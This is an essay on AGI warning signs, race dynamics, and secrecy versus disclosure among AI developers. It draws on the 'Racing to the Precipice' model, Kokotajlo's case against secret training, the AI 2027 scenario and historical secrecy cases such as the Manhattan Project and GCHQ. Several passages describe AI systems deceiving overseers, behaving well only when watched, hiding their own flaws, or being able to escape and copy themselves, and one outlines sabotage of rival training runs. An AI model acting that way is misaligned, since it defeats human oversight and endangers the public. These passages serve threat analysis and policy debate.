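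Only people working now can deal with what comes first. Cotton-Barratt used this fact to favour work on scenarios in which AGI comes soon, while Forethought uses it to favour work on changes that come before AGI, such as AI that alters how people find information and make decisions. Both can be right, since people who expect AGI don't all have to do the same thing. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that uncertainty about timing matters even more for a community's portfolio of work than for any one person's choice.

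### Whether people would act on a warning

The worked example assumed that people who get a warning usually act on it. Yudkowsky gave reasons to doubt this in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke filled the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% responded. In five of eight groups of three, nobody did, even when the smoke made them cough. When a student sat with two actors who pretended not to care, only 10% responded.

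Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky, so everyone acts calm and takes the others' calm as a sign that all is well. Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than a ringing alarm, but when an alarm rings, everyone knows at once that they can leave without looking foolish.

He predicted that no achievement in AI would do the same for AGI, because people can always argue about what an achievement means. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people mostly learned that chess was easier for computers than they had thought. Leading researchers said they would believe AGI was near when they could see how to build it, or when their own work stopped feeling difficult, and neither is likely to happen until AGI is almost here. If everyone did agree that AGI was near, the problem would no longer be neglected, and anyone who had waited until then would be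 too late to help much.

Yudkowsky's prediction has held up fairly well. He expected sceptics to keep objecting, almost until AGI arrived, that no AI wrote computer science papers or held a sensible conversation. AI systems now do both, and experts still disagree about how close AGI is. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as achievements people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI. AI has since managed all of them, but most people didn't conclude that AGI was near. The page's own example of a possible alarm was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI reached that standard in 2025, but people still disagree about whether AGI is close.

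But embarrassment seems a weaker explanation now than it was in 2017, because an official who says AGI is near risks little ridicule when the head of Nvidia says it has already arrived. People who agree that AGI is near can still disagree about what to do, and an alarm wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, agreed with about half of Yudkowsky's essay but thought he was wrong about fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats even though an alarm was also ringing. Ten people died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths in Manchester, all in the restaurant, where some customers had wanted to finish their meals.

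Grace thinks groups usually respond to danger gradually. One person asks whether anyone can smell something, another says it might be smoke, and somebody gets up to look. The first person to leave risks looking foolish, but makes it easier for the next to leave. She thinks concern about recombinant DNA spread this way, from a few scientists to the Asilomar conference, without any single event that convinced everyone. So she advises against rushing into AI safety work just because no alarm will ever sound. She recommends instead asking how much the people around you are suppressing your concern, and correcting for that.

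She also questions whether the groups in the experiment were wrong, since the smoke was harmless and three people who each doubt the danger have more evidence than one. That is a fair criticism of the experiment, but it doesn't show that gradual concern will grow fast enough to deal with AGI. Grace suspects that people will coordinate too late on AI.

She proposes building an alarm. Fire alarms work partly because somebody decided what everyone should do when the bell rings, at a time when there was no danger or social pressure. For AI, people could choose measurable benchmarks in advance and get authorities to agree on the precautions each one triggers. Forethought suggests one such threshold, the point when AI has automated half the labour of machine learning researchers. Outsiders would need the companies to report it, though, and a company that didn't want to trigger the precautions could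 dispute what counts as half.

If Yudkowsky is right, the worked example changes a lot. Suppose others complete the urgent task with probability only 0.3 when they get a warning, because most of them go on arguing. Even with a 90% chance of warning, they complete it with probability 0.28, so someone who is certain to succeed adds 0.72 to the probability that it gets done by doing it now. That is almost as much as in the original case with a 20% chance of warning. A group therefore has little reason to leave the task to others, even if it expects years of public evidence.

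### Making the warning longer

An informed group can raise the chance of warning by telling people what it expects. The discussion so far has assumed that this chance is fixed and that the group can only estimate it.

If we use the original figures, with a 20% chance of warning, and there are ten equally important urgent tasks, a member who works on one of them with a 50% chance of success adds 0.37 of a completed task on average. If speaking out raised the chance of warning to 50%, others would complete each task with probability 0.50 instead of 0.26, which adds 2.4 completed tasks across all ten. Speaking out would need to raise the chance of warning by only about five percentage points to add as much as the direct work.

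One obscure person probably can't do even that, but a large group of insiders might. In 2026, Jack Clark reported in his newsletter *Import AI* that about 1,337 people had signed a statement asking the US government to help pace AI progress. They included senior employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

This sum leaves out the possible harms of speaking. If a warning draws in new competitors, AGI may come sooner and leave less time for all ten tasks. Cotton-Barratt worried that a group that sounded too confident about early AGI would look silly if AGI didn't arrive early, and would then find it harder to draw attention to the later AGI he thought more likely. A group can reduce that danger by giving probabilities instead of dates.

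The group could also try to change what AI transforms first. Forethought considers the silent path unusually dangerous and suggests speeding up other uses of AI, such as tools that help people coordinate, so that society has some practice before superintelligence arrives. This could backfire if the tools also speed up AI research.

A group that keeps quiet makes AGI more likely to surprise everyone else. The group then has to do most of the urgent work itself, with only the people it already has.

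## Secrecy and disclosure in a race between developers

A developer close to AGI has a further reason to keep its progress secret, because rivals who knew about it might hurry and skip safety work. In one well-known game-theoretic model of such a race, the danger can rise as the rivals learn more about each other.

### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has some capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

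score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. With probability s the AI works as intended, and otherwise it causes a disaster.

The race also depends on enmity, e, which measures how much the teams dislike losing. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster. The highest capability a team can have is µ, and every value from 0 to µ is equally likely. Capability mostly decides the race when µ is large, but when µ is small, a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety.

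Suppose there are two teams, with e = 1 and µ = 2. Team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B has 1.3. Each picks the level of safety that serves it best given what the other will do, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. The result depends on what they know:

- If neither team knows any capability, even its own, each expects an even chance of winning. Cutting safety would raise that chance, but the added risk of disaster cancels the gain. Both take full precautions, and A wins safely.
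- If each team knows only its own capability, each sets its safety at half that capability. A chooses 0.75 and wins, with a 25% chance of disaster.
- If both capabilities are public, A knows that B could score 1.3 by taking no precautions at all. To stay ahead, A must cut its own safety to about 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%.

Public knowledge would have helped if the teams had been further apart. If B's capability had been 0.4, A would have seen that it could take full precautions and still win. A would have kept its precautions at 0.75 if it had known only its own capability.

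Across all the capabilities that two such teams might have, close races do more harm than lopsided ones do good. When µ is at least 2, the average chance of disaster is

4 / (3µ²) if each team knows only its own capability

1/µ − 1/(3µ²) if both capabilities are public

The first falls much faster as µ grows. When capabilities are private, only a weak team takes big risks, and a weak team wins only if both are weak. When they are public, two strong teams will also take big risks if they happen to be close. The model's general formulas give these chances of disaster:

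| Race | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the third row, where the teams are less hostile and skill matters little, public information is safer than private. The last row shows that going from two teams to five can increase the danger more than any change in what the teams know.

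The first column is now mostly of historical interest. Armstrong and colleagues thought it roughly described the situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but had no idea how hard AI would be to build. A company today can measure its own models and compare them with earlier ones, so the useful comparison is between private and public capabilities.

That comparison rests on some strong assumptions. The team with the higher score always wins, so luck plays no part. Capabilities are fixed, so no team can copy a rival's methods or use a rival's announcement to raise money. Only the winner's precautions matter. The model also leaves out everyone outside the race, so "public" information is information that the rivals share, and there are no voters, regulators or independent researchers to act on it.

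### Races with some luck

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the weaker side win sometimes. If k is a side's score, the chance that A beats B is

P(A wins) = exp(m·k_A) / (exp(m·k_A) + exp(m·k_B))

The parameter m is called the decisiveness of the race. Suppose two equally capable countries both take full precautions, a safety level of 1, and one then lowers its level to 0.8. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to 55% if m is 1, to 77% if m is 6, and to 98% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the race becomes the one in *Racing to the Precipice*.

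In the plotted example, where the two countries are very hostile, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above about 6. Below that, sacrificing a little safety improves a country's chance of winning so little that even well-matched rivals mostly stop doing it, and rivals still benefit from learning when they are far apart. So the earlier warning about information holds for races in which a slight lead almost guarantees victory, but it reverses in races that depend more on luck.

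How decisive an AGI race would be depends partly on the speed of takeoff. If superintelligence follows AGI within weeks, a one-month lead could decide the race, whereas a takeoff of several years would give the others time to catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues also link decisiveness to how sure people are about what works. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results on fission. Governments hurried and spent relatively less on safety once the estimates narrowed. If AI follows the same pattern, disclosure is safest early and riskiest in the last few months of the race, when outsiders would most want it.

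The historical cases used to illustrate the model suggest that disclosure can either calm a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s, Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American officials believed they were behind and built long-range missiles quickly. In 1961 they learned that they had 40 and the Soviets had four. Accurate information might have calmed that race. But when the Soviets openly launched Sputnik, the US sped up a satellite programme it had neglected. Because these cases were chosen as illustrations, they don't test the model.

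Another of their changes lets the loser run risky experiments too. This fits AI better than the original assumption, because several AI companies already use powerful models internally, and any of them could have an accident without finishing first. With this change, both sides become more careless, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. When both sides' precautions count equally and enmity is 0.9, the level of safety they choose without information can fall by 45%.

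### What a developer can be open about

So far, "information" has meant knowledge of how capable each team is. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) treats capability as one of several things a developer can reveal, along with its code, safety methods and goals.

Bostrom worries most that sharing code and scientific results lets rivals catch up. If a control method takes six months to build and test once the rest of an AI is finished, a developer with a year's lead can do that work and still be first, but one with a month's lead has to skip it or let a rival win. A narrow lead is also a problem if the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. Having more competitors near the front makes it more likely that one of them will go ahead without safeguards.

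Sharing safety methods is good, in his view, as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. Outside critics should help more with safety than with capability, because a team can more easily fool itself about whether its AI is safe than about what its AI can do, which is tested all the time. Being open about goals can also help, since a rival who expects to share in the benefits has less reason to race. In the model, this would lower e.

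Openness about capabilities would help officials and everyone else plan, and a government that wanted to take over the leading project would know when to step in. Bostrom thinks this foresight is probably good on balance, but he notes that openness makes matters worse in the race model.

He also considers starting open and closing later, when the race gets tight. This would avoid some of the danger, but a developer that can close whenever it likes hasn't really promised to share anything. Most groups think they are more responsible than everyone else, so a group that closes for that reason should be a little suspicious of its own reasoning.

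### The case against training AGI in secret

In an April 2025 essay for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo favors openness about capabilities and safety. He thinks leaders would hide AGI from nearly everyone but the president if they feared the public, their rivals and the government. Even entirely selfish leaders, he thinks, would tell the president, who would then see any whistleblower as a traitor.

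The president couldn't judge whether the system was safe, and every expert the White House consulted might leak the secret. A few dozen people would therefore have to make the judgement, and they would also have urgent reasons to use the system, such as preparing for the next war or handling the company's lawsuits. They would have to decide whether the AI should obey leaders who had become corrupt, and work out whether it was behaving well only because people were watching. They might also have to choose between a design whose reasoning people could monitor and a cheaper, more powerful one.

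Kokotajlo expects the group to get at least one important answer wrong. Some flaws lead a system to stop people from noticing and fixing them. When the system is more capable than its overseers and has wide access to the company's computers, one such flaw could cause a catastrophe. He expects a hurried and largely automated programme to produce several. He thinks the most likely result is an AGI that the people in charge wrongly believe is trustworthy.

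More reviewers wouldn't necessarily catch the flaw, since an AI that can deceive fifty experts might deceive ten thousand. But outsiders would have less to lose by finding a problem.

If the system did obey its makers, they would be tempted to have it help them take over the government, and later the world. Kokotajlo also describes a more ordinary scenario, in which leaders who fear being put on trial for their earlier recklessness ask the AI how to avoid it. He doubts that good intentions would be much protection in such chaotic conditions.

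He used to think openness would cause an intense race that somebody careless or aggressive would win, and that the best defence was for good people to get there first. He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever anyone announces. Since he also expects China to learn of AGI by spying, secrecy would do little to slow the race and would mainly keep the public and independent scientists uninformed.

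Besides published test scores and monitored access, Kokotajlo wants chief executives to state publicly that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical, and to promise not to do it. Each company would publish and keep updating a "safety case", a document explaining why it thinks its systems aren't endangering people. Employees could criticise it publicly without asking permission. Companies could adopt these measures voluntarily, and governments could then require them.

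Kokotajlo estimates that his measures would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the systems. The same few people would still make the decisions, but they would hear from a much wider range of critics. He is less sure of these remedies than of the problem, and he accepts that some bad actors would learn things sooner.

### What rivals would gain

Besides China, the developer would be competing with other American companies and with groups that release open models for anyone to download. These competitors probably can't spy as well as a foreign intelligence service can, so they could learn something new from an announcement. A high score shows that a goal is reachable and makes it easier to raise money to pursue it. A remark by an employee might reveal which line of research worked. Researchers with access to the system might even use its answers to train a cheaper imitation,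 a technique called distillation.

The race model gives a rough idea of how much the first effect matters. With five hostile teams and µ = 2, making capabilities public barely changes the danger, because the teams are already skipping most precautions. With five teams and µ = 5, it raises the chance of disaster from 17% to 39%. The effect of announcements therefore depends heavily on whether Kokotajlo is right that rivals are already racing as fast as they can. If he is, announcements would add little danger, but if companies are holding back to some extent, announcements could do serious harm. He gives no measurement that shows which is true.

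A disclosure rule that applied to every company would change the order of the race less than one company's decision to disclose, because the leader would receive information as well as give it away. Losing part of its lead would harm safety only if the leader had meant to use that time for safety work rather than for building something more powerful. But companies that guard their secrets well may also be more careful, in which case a disclosure rule could pass knowledge from careful companies to careless ones.

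These drawbacks differ a good deal between the proposals. Developers can publish test scores and safety cases without revealing the methods behind a system, while direct access can reveal much more to a determined user. From the scores and safety cases, the public could learn most of what it needs to know about how close AGI is. Direct access is harder to replace as a way of finding flaws, which is a reason to keep it, with monitoring, and to offer it first to researchers who have no stake in a rival developer.

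### The gap in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen et al., 2025) describes a scenario in which the public's understanding of AI falls further and further behind its progress. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads its rivals by three to nine months. In late 2026, it releases a cheap version of its model Agent-1, and people argue over whether AI will be bigger than the smartphone.

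By January 2027, OpenBrain has a better model, Agent-2, but doesn't release it, because its safety team has found that the model might be able to escape and copy itself, and because the company would rather use it for research anyway. The only people who know what it can do are a small group in the company, a few dozen American officials and a large number of Chinese spies. China steals the model in February. In March, OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which together can do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at 30 times their speed, and it doesn't release that model either. By April, its researchers can't tell whether Agent-3 has become more honest or just better at lying, and most of those who know about it assume the best.

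The gap widens even though OpenBrain doesn't become much more secretive. With Agent-2, the company improves its algorithms three times as fast as it could without AI, and with Agent-3 four times as fast. At that faster pace, holding back a model for six months hides algorithmic progress that would take two years without AI.

Scott Alexander, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, suggests in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that companies in the middle of an intelligence explosion would rather spend their resources on going faster than on releasing new products. The public could then not know about the best systems, even if no one had planned to deceive it. Open models wouldn't do much to keep the public informed, because in the scenario they are a year or two behind and the whole explosion takes about that long.

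Alexander concludes that safety would depend on perhaps ten people inside the leading company, because campaigns and laws would take too long. He leans towards encouraging people who worry about safety to join AI companies, unless they are so talented that they would speed up the work, but he warns that he hasn't checked this idea with experts. He also thinks it would help a lot if companies published safety cases, which would raise the number of people examining their plans from tens to hundreds.

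The authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from more than 100 people. In a tabletop exercise, players act as company leaders or governments and decide what to do as events unfold. This can reveal a reaction the authors hadn't thought of, or show that a planned twist makes no sense for the person who has to carry it out. It can't show how often something would happen, because the players know they are in a game and start from premises someone else chose.

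A detailed story also tends to seem more probable than it is. If a scenario has ten steps, and each is 80% likely once the previous ones have happened, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. Every added detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely to happen. A reviewer of *AI 2027* in Inference Magazine thought it could be read as a forecast or as speculative fiction, and recommended reading it both ways.

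*AI 2027* presents its story as one of many possible futures. It uses 2027 because that was the single most likely year in its forecasts, but its median dates were somewhat later, and an update in July 2025 pushed one of the main forecasts back by a year and a half. It also says that events in 2027 could plausibly run five times slower or faster than in the story. Despite this uncertainty about timing, it describes how a company could leave the public behind through a series of steps that each seemed reasonable to the people taking them, and anyone who thinks that can't happen would need to say which step would fail.

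### Whether a secret takeoff needs a jump

Many people would doubt that a company could have an intelligence explosion in secret, because its AI would seemingly have to improve suddenly from useful to astonishing. If progress were gradual, competitors would be close behind with products nearly as good, customers would notice the improvement, and several firms would reach each stage at about the same time. Since large jumps are rare in technology, they would expect a secret explosion to be unlikely.

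Customers can see a sudden jump in AI capabilities even when employees see steady acceleration. Suppose a company releases a model every six months, and AI doubles the pace of the company's research after each release. Customers first see an improvement worth six months of ordinary progress, then one worth a year, then one worth two years. An employee who uses the internal system every week sees these improvements as they accumulate. If the company skips a release, customers will see an even bigger jump.

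The objection is stronger on financial grounds. A company that keeps its best model off the market loses sales to rivals with slightly worse models, and it needs a lot of capital for chips and electricity. It could fund itself for a while by selling weaker products and showing its results privately to investors, but those investors would then know about the model.

Other supposed giveaways are less reliable. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but one answering customers' questions looks much like one running thousands of automated researchers. Staff may talk, but the earlier leak calculation suggests that a small group has a fair chance of staying silent for three months. Even if an employee did announce the breakthrough, the public might mistake it for advertising.

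Hiding an intelligence explosion from everyone for years looks very hard, but a developer could hide one from the public for a few months even without a sudden jump in capabilities. The shorter the takeoff, the more those months matter. Hiding it from foreign governments would be much harder, and they can respond in ways the public can't.

### Sabotage

A government that discovers a rival's AGI project may decide to sabotage it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that it would have good reason to, because waiting would risk its own survival. The rival could lose control of a superintelligence and endanger every country, or keep control and do as it likes with the others. They expect the threat of sabotage to hold rivals back, a condition they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

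"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a ladder of possible attacks on a rival's AI project. It starts with spying, then covert sabotage, in which hackers or bribed employees tamper with the training data or the model itself. Training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons, so the developer might not notice the sabotage. Next come open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and then missile strikes. At the top of the ladder, a government threatens targets unrelated to AI.

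Secrecy is a weak defence against attack by a rival. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a single unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging program, would be enough to spy on most AI companies. A data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long to build and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and a rival could sabotage it before it opened. Secrecy can also make an attack more likely, because rumours alone may convince a rival that someone is racing to build superintelligence.

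Disclosure protects a developer only if those who could attack it can tolerate what it discloses. Suppose a rival government expects to suffer 1 unit of harm from retaliation if it attacks the developer, and 10 units if the developer makes a successful bid for dominance. If the attack is sure to work, the rival should attack whenever it puts the chance of a successful bid above 10%. A rumour that raises its estimate to 20% is enough. If inspectors then find an ordinary chatbot service and the estimate drops to 2%, the rival no longer has reason to attack. If they find a real bid for dominance, they confirm that the rival should attack and show it roughly where to aim.

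Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to agree in advance on which projects are unacceptable and how they would respond. Inspections would distinguish those projects from everyday services. An AI could carry out the inspections and report only whether a site was following the rules, so no human inspector would see the developer's code. Alexander also sees room for a deal. If the United States were three months ahead of China, China would have to choose between giving in and doing something drastic, and both sides might prefer to negotiate before China faced that choice.

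The threat may not work well. Nuclear powers could tell whether someone had launched a missile, but AI improves gradually, and two governments could honestly disagree about when a research project had become a bid for dominance. A fast takeoff might be over before intelligence reports reached anyone who could act on them. In *AI 2027*, the United States attacks China's main AI project after China steals Agent-2, but does no serious immediate damage because China has cut its most important computers off from outside networks. Sabotage also can't undo a theft, since the thief keeps a working copy.

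Hendrycks and colleagues nonetheless write that their account already describes the strategic situation between the AI superpowers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests only that such a regime "may be a default". It adds that the threat of attack alone could be enough, if it led countries to avoid provocative projects.

A threat can restrain only people who know about it. If a company and a few officials hid an AGI project from their country's legislature while a foreign government followed it through spies, the country could be attacked over a project its elected representatives had never discussed.

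## Historical cases of secret or sudden technical advances

During the Second World War, Soviet spies followed the American atomic bomb project while most of Congress, which was funding it, didn't know it existed. Kokotajlo uses the bomb as a warning about secret AGI projects. But some of the physicists who foresaw the bomb tried hard to keep quiet about it, and they may have been right to do so.

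### Szilard's pact

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in the early 1930s, before anyone knew of an element that would sustain one. If an atom struck by one neutron released two, those could strike two more atoms, and so on, releasing an enormous amount of energy. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. He expected many people to think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". Britain's leading physicists thought the chain reaction was unworkable and suspected him of wanting money.

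In January 1939 Szilard learned that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them, a process called fission. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to help keep fission research secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilard by assuming the worst and preparing for it.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was working on the same problem. He said that some physicists in New York were worried about bombs, that perhaps nobody should publish, and that he would cable if they agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot and mentioned his own work on fission, but said nothing about secrecy. No cable came, so in March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

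The Columbia physicists had found the same thing, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay their papers. Szilard's friends then spent a few weeks recruiting other laboratories. They won over a group in Washington, the editor of the main American physics journal, two prominent British physicists and Niels Bohr, who was doubtful. Under the plan, physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who was first, but the journals would delay publication while friendly laboratories exchanged copies.

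Joliot's group refused. They believed in open science, and they doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees. If someone else published first, the group might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They had also read a news report that wrongly credited an American group with their discovery, so they thought the secret was already out. On 22 April they published an estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany read it and alerted their governments, and some in the Soviet Union may have done the same.

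Weart considers this a disastrous failure, but the paper alerted both sides in the coming war. A year later in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls worked out that one could separate enough uranium-235 for a bomb, which led to the weapon that destroyed Hiroshima. If the pact had held, it might have delayed the Allies as well as the Germans.

### What the journals gave away

Szilard had more success at keeping a result secret in 1940. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many. Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, had measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and found that it was excellent for this purpose. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested hiding the result, but he withheld it when a senior colleague asked him to. German physicists later made the same measurement, got it wrong and switched to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they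 never got enough of. Weart thinks publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

That is probably the best case for secrecy in the story, and it involved withholding a single number. Withholding it also affected Britain, where physicists still considered carbon an unlikely choice. But Germany had problems besides carbon. According to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, it had no cyclotrons, machines that the Americans would use in enriching uranium.

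Szilard then persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. A few weeks later, two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of the process because they saw no connection between their work and fission. Other physicists protested, which helped a plan that Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had started around the beginning of June. He was asking journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before publishing them. Within weeks the committee had stopped every sensitive American paper on fission, without the government's help.

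Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had worked on fission before the war, noticed that recent American, British and German journals didn't mention it. He correctly inferred that scientists there were working on it in secret, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin, urging him to act. That November Stalin questioned four leading scientists about the bomb and decided to start a project. *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs* (Pais, 1990) cites Igor Golovin, who worked on the Soviet bomb and thought the letter might have played some role, though he said it still wasn't clear what had changed the government's mind.

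Open publication had informed the Soviets too. Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, had already argued for military work on atomic energy, relying mostly on papers published abroad. Soviet physicists then got a hint when their foreign colleagues stopped publishing. An AI company that suddenly went quiet about one line of research would risk giving its rivals a similar hint.

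### Who was surprised in August 1945

At first, the Manhattan Project's managers used money that Congress had approved for other purposes. By 1944 they needed much more, so they asked a few congressional leaders to hide $800 million in a military spending bill. The leaders listed it under "expediting production". In an interview with Statecraft, *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson, who investigated the episode, said she found that only seven or eight legislators knew what the money was for and nobody asked about it in the floor debates. Patterson (1945), in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, wrote that officials had mentioned the project "in a general way" to a House subcommittee in secret sessions.

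Two legislators nearly found out for themselves. Albert Engel, a Republican who toured military sites at his own expense looking for waste, grew suspicious when the army wouldn't let him into its plant at Oak Ridge. He kept asking until Roosevelt approved a visit, which apparently took place only after Roosevelt's death. In June 1943, Senator Harry Truman's committee asked about land purchases in Washington state, where the army was building its plutonium works. Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked Truman to leave the site alone, and he agreed.

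Harry Truman was not told about the atomic bomb project when he replaced Henry Wallace as vice president, although Wallace had known about the uranium research since July 1941, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The Department of Energy's *Harry S. Truman (President of the United States, 1945-1953)* dates Truman's first full briefing to 25 April 1945, nearly two weeks after he became president. He approved the order to use the bomb thirteen weeks after the briefing.

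On 24 July 1945 Truman told Stalin, as casually as he could, that the United States had a new and unusually destructive weapon. Stalin said he was glad to hear it, but he already knew about the bomb from his spies.

The news in August therefore surprised the American public, nearly all of Congress, and the Japanese, whom Truman had decided not to warn. It didn't surprise Stalin, whose country would soon be America's main rival. The possibility of such a bomb had been public for years. In April 1939, Literary Hub notes, the New York Times ran a headline about an "isotope blast" rocking the earth. But very few people knew that somebody had built an atomic bomb.

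This supports the claim that outsiders would be unprepared for AGI and extends it to people not usually considered outsiders. Truman was vice president and had run an investigation that touched on the project.

### What the secret was worth

The secret leaked at least once, to a reporter who didn't publish it. House Speaker Sam Rayburn saw one of the informed congressmen talking to the reporter and looking guilty, so he took the reporter aside and told him that a good American wouldn't write about it. Edmondson points out that the wartime press worked under far more censorship than it would today. An AI company can threaten to sue its own staff, but it has no comparable power over a newspaper.

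In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, Groves (1945) wrote that America's future would be "much safer" if it kept its lead. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949, just over four years after the first American test. Secrecy probably explains little of that delay, given how much Stalin knew. According to Pais, serious work on the Soviet bomb began only after the war in Europe ended, and the first reactor started up in December 1946. When the project's leader, Igor Kurchatov, showed Stalin the plutonium for the first bomb, he said it was all they had, which suggests the Soviets were short of material more than of information.

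Stolen information can also be wrong. When the spy Klaus Fuchs was arrested, Robert Oppenheimer told Pais that he hoped Fuchs had given the Russians everything he knew about the hydrogen bomb, because it would set them back several years.

Secrecy let the Manhattan Project's managers spend large sums of public money without public debate. Friendly-HI wanted the same benefit for AGI, and the project shows that it is possible, at least in wartime. But the managers had a declared war and the president's support, and they still had to tell the leaders of Congress when money ran short. If their main purpose was to stay ahead of rivals, they did better against Germany than against the Soviet Union, whose spies they failed to keep out.

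### Public-key cryptography

In the 1970s GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, discovered how to encrypt messages without first sharing a secret key, and kept the discovery secret for a quarter of a century with no rival project to beat. Until then, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a key, and distributing keys to the armed forces was expensive. James Ellis, a GCHQ cryptographer, thought sharing a key was unavoidable until he read a wartime Bell Telephone report about a way to protect phone calls. The person receiving the call would add noise to the line and then subtract it, which an eavesdropper couldn't do. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls realising in bed one night that coded messages could work in a similar way if the recipient took part in the encryption. He proved in 1970 that this was possible in principle.

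Ellis didn't know enough number theory to make his idea practical. Clifford Cocks, who had just joined GCHQ from a PhD in the subject, found a method in one evening in 1973. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and gives out the product, which anyone can use to encrypt a message. Decrypting the message requires the original primes, which are very hard to recover from the product.

His colleague Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a key over an open line. Suppose they publicly choose the numbers 3 and 17. Ann secretly picks 5 and Ben secretly picks 7. Ann works out 3⁵, divides by 17 and sends Ben the remainder, which is 5. Ben does the same with 3⁷ and sends her 11. Ann then raises Ben's 11 to the power of her secret 5, and Ben raises the 5 he received to the power of his secret 7. After dividing by 17, both get a remainder of 10, which is their key. An eavesdropper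 sees 3, 17 and the two remainders, 5 and 11, but not the key. Working out the key from these is easy with numbers this small, but extremely slow with large enough ones.

Academics soon found all of this for themselves:

| Discovery | At GCHQ | In public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret key | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| The method using prime numbers | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
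| Agreeing on a key over an open line | Williamson, August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months |

The dates are those of the written reports, and Williamson had his idea well before he wrote it up. Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption* describes how Ellis read the first paper by the American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman in July 1976 and judged that they had little idea how to make their concept work. A month later they had done it, without needing a leak. An informed group that knows outsiders' work only from their publications can easily underestimate them, because the publications are months behind the work.

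The earlier calculation of how long a secret lasts included only leaks by members. Suppose that outsiders also have a 25% chance each year of making the discovery themselves. Even if no member talks, the group has a 42% chance of still being the only one with the discovery after three years. If it has 20 members, each with a 1% yearly chance of talking, that falls to 23%.

GCHQ seems to have done very little with its head start. It told its allies and seriously considered building a system, but decided that the special hardware would cost too much and run too slowly. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, Cocks says this was the right decision at the time, since the aim had been to save money. According to Bruce Schneier's newsletter Crypto-Gram, the first military device to use public-key methods was the STU-III secure telephone, built in the mid-1980s, long after academics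 had published the technique.

*NSAM 160* reports that Bobby Inman, while director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), claimed without offering proof that the agency had public-key cryptography a decade before Diffie and Hellman. It also suggests that the project to build the STU-III, a secure telephone, began in the mid-1970s. If so, the NSA may have started using the idea before the public knew of it, but the telephone still arrived about a decade after the academics' papers.

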